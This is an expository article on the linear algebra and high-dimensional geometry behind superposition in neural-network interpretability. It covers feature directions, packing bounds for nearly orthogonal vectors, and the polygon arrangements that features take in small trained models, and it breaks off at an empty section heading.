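# High-dimensional geometry, sparse coding and linear algebra in interpretability theory

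## What does it mean for a network to store features as directions?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour in terms of the quantities it computes internally. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of trained weights and adds a constant to each result. Many layers then apply a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each entry in a layer's output is a *neuron*, and its value on a given input is its *activation*.

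Much of interpretability theory studies directions in the space of neuron activations rather than individual neurons, using mathematics from linear algebra and the study of sparse signals. It does so because examining neurons one at a time works well only if each responds to one kind of thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires for the colour red, another for a left-facing curve and another for a dog snout. Some neurons in real vision models behave this way, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

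### Vectors, angles and matrices

An *activation vector* is the list of d numbers that a layer produces for one input. It can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. The *inner product* of two vectors u and v, written ⟨u, v⟩, is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The length of u is the square root of ⟨u, u⟩. For vectors of length 1, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (*orthogonal*), and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1 and their inner product is 0.6, so the angle between them is about 53 degrees.

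A *basis* is a set of d vectors such that every vector in the space can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The standard basis has one vector per neuron. A change of basis describes the same vector with different numbers. Among changes of basis, rotations matter most below because they preserve all lengths and inner products.

A matrix with d rows and m columns is a *linear map*. It takes a list of m numbers and returns the sum of its columns, each weighted by the corresponding number. Its *rank* is the number of dimensions that its outputs fill, which can exceed neither d nor m. An *eigenvector* of a square matrix is a vector that the matrix merely stretches, and the *eigenvalue* is the factor. An eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that the matrix erases. (The singular value decomposition, which matters for attention heads, extends the idea to matrices that are not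 square.)

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these ideas with a layer that has only two dimensions in which to represent colour. Red is assigned to (1, 0), green to (−1/2, √3/2) and blue to (−1/2, −√3/2), three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other. Their three-by-three table of inner products, the *Gram matrix*, has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. It has rank 2, with eigenvalues 3/2, 3/2 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is (1, 1, 1), which means that equal amounts of red, green and blue cancel out. A dark red with components (1/3, 0, 0) therefore lands on the same point as a salmon with components (1, 2/3, 2/3), since the two differ by equal amounts of all three colours. If mixtures may contain at most two of the colours, each point determines its colour, but white and salmon can no longer be represented. Three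 features fit into two dimensions here only because of this restriction on which of them may occur together.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The general form of the colour example is an equation. Write d for the number of dimensions, m for the number of features and k for the largest number of features active on any one input, as do Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. A *feature* is a property of the input with a numerical value, for instance whether a text is a question, or whether it is about dogs. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that an activation vector h is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per feature:

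h = Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here zᵢ is the value of feature i on the input, aᵢ is its *feature direction*, and the columns of the matrix A are the feature directions. Any one piece of text covers only a few of the possible subjects, so z is usually *k-sparse*, meaning that at most k of its m entries are nonzero.

In a transformer, the architecture of most large language models, h is often a state of the *residual stream*. The model keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and every component reads from that vector and adds its output to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel.

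The equation is linear because of two properties, which are called composition as addition and intensity as scaling in a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Features that occur together add their vectors, and a stronger feature adds a longer vector in the same direction. The features themselves can be arbitrarily complex. Elhage and colleagues stress that they are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input, and that only the step from feature values to activations is linear.

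The hypothesis is always about a particular list of features. If each neuron's own activation counts as a feature, A becomes the identity matrix and the equation is true of any network. The hypothesis is a substantive claim only when the features are properties a person could recognise and few of them are active at once. The evidence concerns features of this kind. In word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word, the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found linear directions for the language of a text, for attributes of people and places, and for particular landmarks. Results like these support the hypothesis for individual features, but they do not establish that a sum of such terms accounts for the whole vector. Prieto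 and colleagues accordingly write the equation with an approximation sign.

To get a feature's value back out of h, the simplest method is to take the inner product with some *probe direction* bᵢ. Substituting the equation for h gives

⟨bᵢ, h⟩ = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + the sum, over every other feature j, of zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩

The first term is the signal. The rest is *interference*, the error that other active features cause because their directions overlap with the probe. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from above, and only the second is active, with value 1. A probe along the first feature's direction returns 0.6, even though that feature is inactive. The probe (1, −0.75) has an inner product of 1 with the first direction and 0 with the second, so it returns the first feature's value exactly. A good probe can therefore point in a different direction from its feature, and two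 overlapping features in two dimensions don't have to interfere.

This repair fails once m exceeds d. Reading every feature perfectly with linear probes on every input would require the m-by-m table of inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ to be the identity matrix, which has rank m. But the table is the product of an m-by-d matrix and a d-by-m matrix, so its rank is at most d. Some interference therefore remains for any choice of directions and probes. Packing bounds limit how small it can be. A nonlinear reader might still remove it, since a vector can represent a feature linearly without making it linearly accessible.

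### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Elhage and colleagues use *superposition* to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) instead defines it geometrically, applying the word to any two features whose directions have a non-zero inner product. Prieto and colleagues require that each feature in a set overlap with at least one other and that a single decoder can recover them all to a stated accuracy. They measure accuracy by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. R² is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the feature's average.

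The definitions disagree about easy cases. The pair (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is in superposition for Prieto and colleagues, though there are only two features in two dimensions, and is not for Elhage and colleagues. The recovery condition is worth having all the same. Any number of arrows will go into a plane, and the arrangement is of interest only if the values survive. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, adopt the two-part definition for this reason, and also because it separates superposition from polysemantic neurons. (In their formulas, as in those of Prieto and colleagues, d counts features and m counts dimensions.)

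A rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic without creating superposition under any of the three definitions. If two features in two dimensions each have their own neuron, their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (1/√2, 1/√2) and (−1/√2, 1/√2). The first neuron's activation becomes (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and the second's becomes (z₁ + z₂)/√2. Each neuron now responds to both features, so someone inspecting neurons one by one would call both polysemantic. The inner product of the two directions is still −1/2 + 1/2 = 0, so a probe along either direction recovers its feature with no interference, and rotating back restores the original code.

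When features outnumber neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, because there are too few for each feature to have its own. Polysemantic neurons are therefore expected under superposition, but they are weak evidence for it, because they also occur when features are merely misaligned with neurons. Overlap between feature directions can also be helpful. When Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur together in a text, "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas", because the two words tend to appear together and the overlap between their directions moved the reading for "Christmas" toward the correct value.

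Inspecting single neurons makes sense only if the layer has a *privileged basis*, Elhage and colleagues' term for when something in the architecture makes the coordinate axes special. A ReLU does this because it acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating a vector, applying the ReLU and rotating back generally gives a different result from applying the ReLU alone. This may encourage features to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. A word embedding has no privileged basis, because one could multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and the weights that follow by its inverse, which would change the coordinates without changing the model's outputs.

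By the same argument, the residual stream should have no privileged basis, but measurements show that it has one. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional residual stream and found 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer that took extreme values. They also measured the kurtosis of the activations, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features lay along random directions, the kurtosis should be about 3, the value for a normal distribution. It was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same vectors, so the extreme values were tied to the coordinate axes.

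The obvious explanations failed when tested. Removing the dependence on coordinates from the model's normalisation step left the effect in place. Models that randomly rotated the stream on every read and write during training performed essentially as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer does not need the special axes. That left Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. The three researchers only provisionally identified it as the cause. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the extreme coordinates in a model of 12 million parameters and found that they did not appear when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. This is good support for the diagnosis, though from a much smaller model. The algebra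 correctly described which functions the architecture can express, but not how training picks one of them.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest possible case of superposition in full. Two independent features, z₁ and z₂, each take the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the layer has one dimension. The first feature has the direction +1 and the second has the direction −1, so the layer holds the single number h = z₁ − z₂. A ReLU reader estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). The best linear reader, found by least squares, estimates the first feature as p + h/2.

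| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU reader's estimates of z₁, z₂ | Linear estimate of z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1−p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | p |
| first only | p(1−p) | 1 | 1, 0 | p + 1/2 |
| second only | p(1−p) | −1 | 0, 1 | p − 1/2 |
| both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) | p |

The ReLU reader errs only when both features are active, because they then cancel and the layer looks empty. This happens with probability p², and the error on each feature is then 1, so the mean squared error per feature is p². The variance of a feature is p(1−p). Hence

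R² = 1 − p²/(p(1−p)) = 1 − p/(1−p)

At p = 0.1 this is 0.89, at p = 0.01 it is 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear reader does no better when the features are rare. Its error on z₁ is (z₁ + z₂)/2 − p, which is half the sum of the features minus the mean of that half-sum, and h contains only their difference. The variance of this error is p(1−p)/2, half the variance of the feature, so R² is 1/2 for every p. Errors become less frequent as p falls, but the feature's variance shrinks at the same rate. Replacing +1 and −1 with any other two non-zero numbers would not help, because the best linear R² scores for the two independent features always add up to 1, so improving one score lowers the other.

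The non-linear reader is more accurate than the linear one only when the features are sparse enough, with p below 1/3. Above that threshold, its R² drops below 1/2. Sharing the dimension also has a lower error than storing the first feature alone only when p is below 1/3. Storing the first feature and always guessing the average for the second gives a total squared error of p(1−p), while the shared code with its ReLU reader gives 2p². At p = 0.01, these errors are 0.0099 and 0.0002.

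If the standard is an R² of at least 0.95, one dimension can hold two features for a ReLU reader, provided that p is below about 0.048, and one for a linear reader. With no restriction on the reader, there is no limit. For example, if the two features have directions 1 and 2 instead of +1 and −1, h takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the four patterns, so a look-up table recovers both features without error. Further features with directions 4, 8 and 16 fit in the same way, like binary digits. Shi and colleagues make the general point that width alone sets no limit unless the precision of the layer's values is also specified. But recovering the first feature from this code requires distinguishing odd values of h from even ones, which a single weighted sum followed by a ReLU cannot do, so the next layer of a network could not use the feature in one step.

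The dependence on the reader matters in practice because researchers usually test for a feature by fitting a linear probe. On the +1 and −1 code at p = 0.01, such a probe would explain half of the feature's variance, while a single ReLU explains 99 per cent. As Shi and colleagues warn, a low score on a linear probe does not show that the feature is absent.

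## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space?

A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so if a layer has more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. The *overlap* of two unit vectors is the absolute value of their inner product. The *coherence* of a set of unit vectors, μ, is the largest overlap between any two vectors in the set. If each probe points along its own feature's direction, any one other feature with value 1 changes the probe's reading by at most μ.

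For a fixed μ, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d. But at the widths of real language models, the number this guarantees depends so strongly on μ that it can be enormous or too small to be useful.

### Random directions

The simplest way to find nearly orthogonal directions is to flip coins. Set each of a vector's d coordinates to +1/√d or −1/√d at random, which makes its length exactly 1. The inner product of two such vectors is a sum of d terms, each +1/d or −1/d with equal probability. The terms mostly cancel. Their sum has variance 1/d, so its typical size is 1/√d, or 1/64 ≈ 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of a model such as Llama 2 7B. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, limits how often the cancellation fails:

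P(|⟨u, v⟩| > μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2)

This is an example of *concentration of measure*. If we call any point on a high-dimensional sphere the north pole, almost all of the surface lies close to the equator, at nearly a right angle to the pole.

A set of m vectors contains m(m−1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one pair overlaps by more than μ is at most the sum of the individual pairs' probabilities (the *union bound*), which is less than m² exp(−dμ²/2). If m is at most exp(dμ²/4), this probability is below 1, so at least one outcome of the coin flips has no such pair. A set of about exp(dμ²/4) directions with coherence at most μ therefore exists. The proof by Garg and colleagues also implies that a set a tenth this size is easy to find, since a single random draw succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time.

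For d = 4,096, the guarantee is as follows.

| Largest overlap μ | Smallest angle | Exponent dμ²/4 | Directions guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 88.0° | 1.25 | about 3 |
| 0.05 | 87.1° | 2.56 | about 13 |
| 0.1 | 84.3° | 10.24 | about 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 78.5° | 40.96 | about 6 × 10¹⁷ |

Halving the permitted overlap μ divides the exponent by four. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the argument guarantees only 13 directions at μ = 0.05, far fewer than the 4,096 in an orthogonal basis. It guarantees more than 4,096 only when μ is above about 0.09.

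The phrase "exponentially many" leaves out this dependence. A LessWrong post, *Here are some simple Math facts rarely taught*, describes "exponentially much room" for almost orthogonal vectors. The University of Washington lecture notes *521 lecture 7* prove the exponential count with the same coin flips, and give angles between 88 and 92 degrees as an example of "close to 90". The theorem is correct, but for those angles the exponent is only about 0.0003d, and the theorem doesn't guarantee more vectors than an orthogonal basis has until d reaches about 34,000. The widest model listed in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) is PaLM, with 18,432 dimensions.

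When the allowed overlap is small, deliberate constructions can fit many more directions than coin flips, so a weak guarantee does not mean that the space is full. A *Hadamard matrix* is a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal, and one exists for every power of 2. Dividing its rows by √d gives a second orthonormal basis, and each vector in it overlaps each standard basis vector by exactly 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, the two bases together give 8,192 directions with coherence 1/64, about 0.016.

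Luisto also searched for good sets numerically by drawing random vectors, projecting orthonormal bases down from higher dimensions, and pushing vectors apart as if they were points that repel each other. In 768 dimensions, the best set of 8,000 vectors had a coherence of 0.082. The random argument guarantees only about four vectors at that coherence. These searches don't establish the maximum, but they show that the guarantee can be far below the number of vectors that fit at moderate widths.

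### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Discussions of superposition often derive the exponential count from a more general theorem, which William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. Take any N points in a Euclidean space of any dimension, and any ε between 0 and 1. If d is greater than about 8 ln(N)/ε², there is a linear map L into d dimensions such that every pair of points x and y satisfies

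(1−ε)‖x−y‖² ≤ ‖Lx−Ly‖² ≤ (1+ε)‖x−y‖²

The original dimension does not appear in the condition. To obtain nearly orthogonal directions, apply the lemma to the m standard basis vectors of an m-dimensional space together with the origin. Including the origin ensures that lengths survive as well as distances. The inner product of two images is

⟨Lx, Ly⟩ = (‖Lx‖² + ‖Ly‖² − ‖Lx−Ly‖²)/2

Each squared length is within ε of 1 and the squared distance is within 2ε of 2, so the inner product lies between −2ε and 2ε. Rescaling the images to length 1 raises the limit slightly, to 2ε/(1−ε). Setting ε to roughly μ/2 gives about exp(dμ²/32) directions, which is again exponential in dμ², but with an exponent one-eighth as large as before.

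That factor of eight matters in practice. With 768 dimensions and overlaps up to 1/3, Luisto finds that the lemma guarantees about 13 directions. The coin-flip argument guarantees about 1.8 billion. The lemma's guarantee is so much weaker because the lemma preserves distances within an arbitrary set of points, which is more than near-orthogonality requires.

### Spherical codes and Rankin's bound

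Coding theorists study a closely related problem. A *spherical code* is a set of points on the unit sphere in which no two points have an inner product above a chosen limit. The limit applies to the signed inner product, so two opposite points are as well separated as possible. Limiting the absolute value instead, as a bound on coherence does, is equivalent to requiring the code to contain the opposite of each of its points.

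The best spherical codes are unknown in most dimensions, and simple volume arguments give poor estimates. One such method is to draw non-overlapping caps of equal size around the points and divide the sphere's area by the area of one cap. Luisto calculates that this allows about 7 × 10¹¹⁶ exactly orthogonal directions in 768 dimensions, where the true maximum is 768. The estimate is too high because it ignores the gaps between caps, which make up most of the sphere's area.

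Robert Rankin proved that at most 2d unit vectors in d dimensions can have pairwise inner products of zero or less. This bound is exact, because the d standard basis vectors and their opposites reach it. The proof is by induction on the dimension. We pick one vector v from the set and subtract from each of the others its component along v. Each removed component is zero or points opposite to v, so removing them cannot make any pairwise inner product positive. At most one vector, the exact opposite of v, becomes zero. The rest now lie in d−1 dimensions, where by induction there are at most 2(d−1) of them. Including v and its opposite gives at most 2d.

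Rankin's bound matters for ReLU networks because a ReLU turns negative interference on an inactive feature into zero. The previous section's code, which stores two features along +1 and −1, is the case d = 1. In 4,096 dimensions, at most 8,192 features can avoid positive overlaps. With more features than that, activity in some feature raises the reading of another, and the network needs another mechanism, such as a negative bias, to suppress the false signal. Exponentially many features fit only if small positive overlaps are allowed.

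### How small the overlaps can be

The constructions so far show that certain sets exist. To find a limit that applies to every set, let the columns of A be m unit feature directions, with m greater than d, and let G be their Gram matrix. Each diagonal entry of G is 1, so their sum, the trace, is m. The trace also equals the sum of the eigenvalues, at most d of which are non-zero because G has rank at most d.

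The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that d numbers with sum m have squares that add up to at least m²/d, with equality when all the numbers are the same. For a symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared eigenvalues is also the sum of all the squared entries. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves

sum of ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩² over all i ≠ j ≥ m²/d − m = m(m−d)/d

Equality holds exactly when G has d eigenvalues equal to m/d, or equivalently when AAᵀ = (m/d)I. A set of vectors whose outer products add up to a multiple of the identity is a *tight frame*. It covers the space evenly, in that the squared inner products of any unit vector u with the m vectors add up to m/d. The three colour directions at 120 degrees form a unit-norm tight frame. Their six ordered pairs each contribute 1/4, for a total of 3/2, which is the minimum for m = 3 and d = 2.

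When m is much larger than d, the average squared overlap between m random directions in d dimensions is close to the minimum possible. The random average is 1/d, and the minimum is (m−d)/(d(m−1)). With 131,072 features in 4,096 dimensions, the random average is only 3 per cent above the minimum. A designed arrangement can therefore reduce the average only slightly, although it might still reduce the overlap between the pairs that overlap most.

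For the worst pair, the *Welch bound* follows from the same calculation, because the largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the average:

μ ≥ √((m−d)/(d(m−1)))

For the same 131,072 features, the Welch bound is about 0.015. By the random argument, a set of that size exists with coherence about 0.107, so the lowest possible coherence lies between these two values, which differ by a factor of about seven. Increasing m further barely raises the Welch bound, which stays below 1/√d for any m.

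A set of directions reaches the Welch bound exactly when it is a tight frame and all its overlaps are equal. Such a set is called an *equiangular tight frame*. The three colour directions are an example, as are the six lines through opposite corners of an icosahedron, which all overlap by 1/√5. Five directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, an arrangement that also appears in small trained networks, form a tight frame but not an equiangular one. As Shi and colleagues note, their total squared overlap is the minimum possible, 7.5. However, their individual overlaps are about 0.31 and 0.81, and the larger exceeds the Welch bound of 0.61.

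An equiangular set in d dimensions has a size m of at most d(d+1)/2. This is the dimension of the space of symmetric d-by-d matrices, which contains the outer products aᵢaᵢᵀ. The inner products between different outer products are the squared overlaps. If those are all equal and less than 1, the outer products are linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than the space has dimensions. For many values of m below this limit, no equiangular tight frame exists.

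The case of slightly more than d vectors in d dimensions is better understood. For example, d+1 vectors pointing to the corners of a regular simplex overlap by only 1/d. For a fixed number of extra vectors and large d, *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes* (2018) links the smallest possible coherence to the existence of large sets of equiangular lines, and determines this coherence when the number of extra vectors is 1, 2, 3, 7 or 23.

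### Why the exponential count is nearly optimal

Rearranging the Welch bound gives a limit on m. If μ is less than 1/√d, as *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) sets out,

m ≤ d(1−μ²)/(1−dμ²)

In 4,096 dimensions, a coherence of 0.01 therefore permits at most 6,936 directions, so no construction can produce exponentially many at that tolerance. But once μ reaches 1/√d, the denominator is zero and the argument gives no limit.

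Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, covers larger overlaps. The theorem concerns an m-by-m matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries at most μ in absolute value, where μ is at least 1/√m and below 1/2. There is a constant c > 0 such that every matrix of this kind satisfies

rank ≥ c ln(m)/(μ² ln(1/μ))

The proof raises each entry of the matrix to a power r. The diagonal entries stay at 1, while the others shrink to at most μʳ. For large enough r, a suitably sized block of the new matrix is so close to the identity that the trace argument gives a high lower bound on its rank. But the r-th power of an inner product is also an inner product of longer vectors, whose entries are products of r of the original coordinates. The number of distinct products depends only on r and the original matrix's rank, and it gives an upper bound on the new matrix's rank. Combining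 the two bounds gives the theorem.

The Gram matrix of m directions in d dimensions has rank at most d, so ln(m) is at most a constant times dμ² ln(1/μ). Random directions achieve ln(m) = dμ²/4, so no arrangement can improve on their exponent by more than a factor of ln(1/μ), up to constants. The same bound holds when the probes differ from the feature directions, because the matrix of inner products between probes and features also has rank at most d.

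"Nearly optimal" describes the exponent, where a small factor has a large effect on the count. Multiplying the exponent by four would turn 28,000 directions into 6 × 10¹⁷. Alon's theorem leaves c unspecified, so it does not show how close 28,000 is to the maximum at μ = 0.1.

### From pairs of directions to sums

Vectors in trained models are often far from orthogonal. Luisto measured the cosine similarity (the inner product after rescaling to unit length) between the input embeddings of different tokens. The mean was 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.53 in DistilBERT. Both models have 768 dimensions, and random vectors would average 0. Features could still be nearly orthogonal, because a token's embedding may combine many features, and two tokens that share some of them should have similar embeddings.

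Feature directions can be far from orthogonal and still be readable. Garg and colleagues start from nearly orthogonal vectors cᵢ and form the feature directions by adding a multiple of one common vector to each, which can make them almost parallel. The probes are the same cᵢ plus a multiple of a second common vector, nearly orthogonal to the first. Each probe still has an inner product near 1 with its own feature and near 0 with the others, so sparse combinations remain readable. The construction requires long vectors, because if all feature directions and probes have length close to 1 and the reading errors are small, the feature directions must be nearly orthogonal.

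Near-orthogonality does not guarantee that we can recover several active features from their sum. Let μ be the largest absolute inner product between any two of the unit feature directions. If at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, the interference when reading any feature is at most kμ. With ten active features and μ = 0.1, this bound is 1, as large as the strongest possible signal.

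The standard and Hadamard bases show that the problem can be more serious than a noisy reading. In four dimensions, all overlaps between directions in the two bases are 0 or 1/2, and

(1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 + (1, 1, −1, −1)/2

Both sides equal (1, 1, 0, 0), so two entirely different pairs of features produce the same activation. The same construction works in 4,096 dimensions with the Hadamard matrix built by repeated doubling, where 64 standard basis vectors can have the same sum as 64 Hadamard vectors, although no two of the 128 directions overlap by more than 1/64. If both combinations can occur, no decoder, linear or otherwise, can recover which features were active.

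## Why do small trained networks arrange features as polygons and polytopes?

Packing bounds limit which arrangements of directions are possible, but training selects one of them. Elhage and colleagues studied this selection in a network small enough to inspect completely. The network compresses a list of m feature values into d dimensions and rebuilds the list from them. When features are rare, the trained feature directions form opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Short calculations with the network's loss (the error that training minimises) explain most of these shapes and show which assumptions they depend on.

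### The loss as a packing problem

Each of the m features is zero with probability 1−p and otherwise takes a random value, uniform between 0 and 1. The features are independent of one another. From the list x of their values, the network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has d rows and m columns. Its column wᵢ is the direction of feature i. It is also the probe direction for that feature, because the second step reuses W. The vector b holds a constant, or *bias*, for each feature. The loss is the average squared difference between x and x′, with each feature's error weighted by its *importance*.

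Without the ReLU, sharing dimensions between features never reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose that all features are equally important and all stored directions have length 1. In units of one feature's variance, storing all m features in d dimensions gives an error of at least m(m−d)/d, the minimum total squared overlap. Storing d features orthogonally and ignoring the rest gives a smaller error, m−d. The best linear network performs principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the d directions along which the data vary most.

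With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, making each feature 70 per cent as important as the one before. When the features were dense, the network kept the five most important. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

To find out why, we can group the inputs by the number of active features:

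L = (1−p)ᵐL₀ + p(1−p)ᵐ⁻¹L₁ + p²(1−p)ᵐ⁻²L₂ + …

Here Lₖ is the expected error summed over all choices of k active features. L₀ only penalises positive biases. For L₁, take all biases as zero and all importances as equal. If feature i alone is active, with value v, its own reading is ‖wᵢ‖²v and the reading of any other feature j is ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩v). The average of v² is 1/3, so

L₁ = (1/3) × the sum over i of [(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + the sum over j ≠ i of ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩)²]

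The first term is zero when wᵢ has length 1. The second is interference, and negative overlaps add nothing to it. For a fixed number of stored features of length 1, minimising L₁ means placing points on a sphere so that the sum of their squared positive overlaps is as small as possible. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons on a sphere settle when they repel one another. With L₁, however, the repulsion stops once two points are 90 degrees apart.

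Rankin's bound allows at most 2d unit vectors with no positive overlaps, so L₁ can be zero for up to 2d stored features. Exactly 2d such vectors can be arranged in only one way. The set must contain −v for every vector v in it, which follows from the induction that proves the bound. Any other vector u in the set has a non-positive inner product with both v and −v, so it is orthogonal to both. The directions therefore form d mutually perpendicular opposite pairs, which Elhage and colleagues call *antipodal*.

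### Dimensions per feature

In their main experiment on geometry, Elhage and colleagues used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and varied the sparsity. A stored feature has a squared length near 1 and an ignored feature has one near 0, so the sum of the squared entries of W roughly counts the stored features. Dividing 30 by this sum gives the number of dimensions per feature. This number fell as sparsity increased, but it levelled off at 1 and again, over a wide range of sparsity, at 1/2, where the features formed antipodal pairs.

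For a single feature, they define the *dimensionality*

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / the sum over all j of ⟨ŵᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes j = i. A feature orthogonal to all others has dimensionality 1, and a member of an antipodal pair has 1/(1+1) = 1/2. In the regular pentagon, the inner products are 0.309 between neighbours and −0.809 otherwise, so the denominator is 1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)² = 2.5 and the dimensionality is 2/5. Dimensionality is a measure of geometry and not of error, because it counts the negative overlaps that the ReLU makes harmless when one feature is active.

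The trained features clustered at five fractions between 0 and 1:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality | Positive overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | none |
| triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | none |
| antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | none |
| pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | some |
| square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | some |

L₁ is zero for the tetrahedron, the triangle and the pair, so the choice between them depends on inputs with two active features. Suppose that active features always have the value 1. Each shape holds n+1 features in n dimensions, with all overlaps equal to −1/n. A second active feature lowers the first one's reading by 1/n, and each feature has n possible partners, so the squared error per feature is about p²/n. Tetrahedra have a third of the error of pairs, but they store only 4/3 features per dimension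 instead of 2. When features are rare and many are still unstored, the additional features that pairs store reduce the loss by more than the pairs' larger error increases it.

Storing more than two features per dimension causes errors even when only one feature is active. With five features in two dimensions, two antipodal pairs store four features and ignore the fifth, which we can count as a loss of 1. In a pentagon, each active feature raises its two neighbours' readings by 0.309 times its value, for a total loss of 5 × 2 × 0.309² ≈ 0.95 in the same units. The pentagon's loss is only slightly lower, which may partly explain why pairs persist over such a wide range of sparsities. Trained networks reduce the pentagon's loss further by learning a slightly negative bias, which shrinks the false readings, and adjusting the vectors' lengths to compensate.

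These calculations assume that hardly any features are active together. But with 400 features and p = 0.01, four are active on average, and only about 7 per cent of inputs have exactly one. The calculations still apply because the trained networks place small groups of features in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so features in different groups do not interfere. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement a *tegum product*, a term from geometry. Within a single pentagon at p = 0.01, one feature is active on about 5 per cent of inputs, and two or more on only 0.1 per cent.

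The trained features cluster at 2/3 and 1/2 but not at 3/5, which supports this reading. Five electrons on an ordinary sphere settle into a triangular bipyramid, which consists of a triangle and a pair of points on a line perpendicular to it. The whole bipyramid would give 3/5, because it has five points in three dimensions, while 2/3 and 1/2 are the values for the triangle and the pair separately.

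### Jumps between arrangements

With two features and one dimension, we can compare the candidate arrangements exactly. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I, and set the biases to zero. Ignoring the second feature gives a loss of Ip/3, and ignoring the first gives p/3. Storing them in opposite directions causes an error only when both are active. The error on each feature is then the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is 1/6, so the loss is (1+I)p²/6. Sharing the dimension is better than ignoring the second feature when p is below 2I/(1+I), and better than ignoring the first when p is below 2/(1+I). If one feature is ten times as important as the other, sharing gives the lowest loss only when p is below about 0.18.

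Two loss curves cross at these boundaries, so the lowest available loss is continuous but its slope changes abruptly. Physicists call this a *first-order* phase change. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many settings of I and p and found similarly sharp boundaries.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the bias-free case exactly and showed that the list of candidates was incomplete. He found another region, in which both weights are close to 1/√2 and the network stores only the sum of the features. When the features are equally important, the loss in this region is p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the antipodal code's loss once p exceeds 4/7. McGrath also found that the best weights change smoothly, rather than jumping, across one of the boundaries.

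Larger arrangements also jump. When Elhage and colleagues stored five features in two dimensions, with each active 5 per cent of the time, they obtained a regular pentagon. As they made one feature rarer, the other four moved towards it, until the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs with the rare feature at zero. In the simplified loss comparison above, the pairs have the lower loss once the fifth feature is less than 94 per cent as frequent as the others. Training can lower the pentagon's loss by distorting its shape and adjusting the biases, so in practice the pentagon persists until the fifth feature is somewhat rarer than that. Features also jump between dimensionalities during training, and the loss drops abruptly when they do.

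### Why the dimensionalities add up to d

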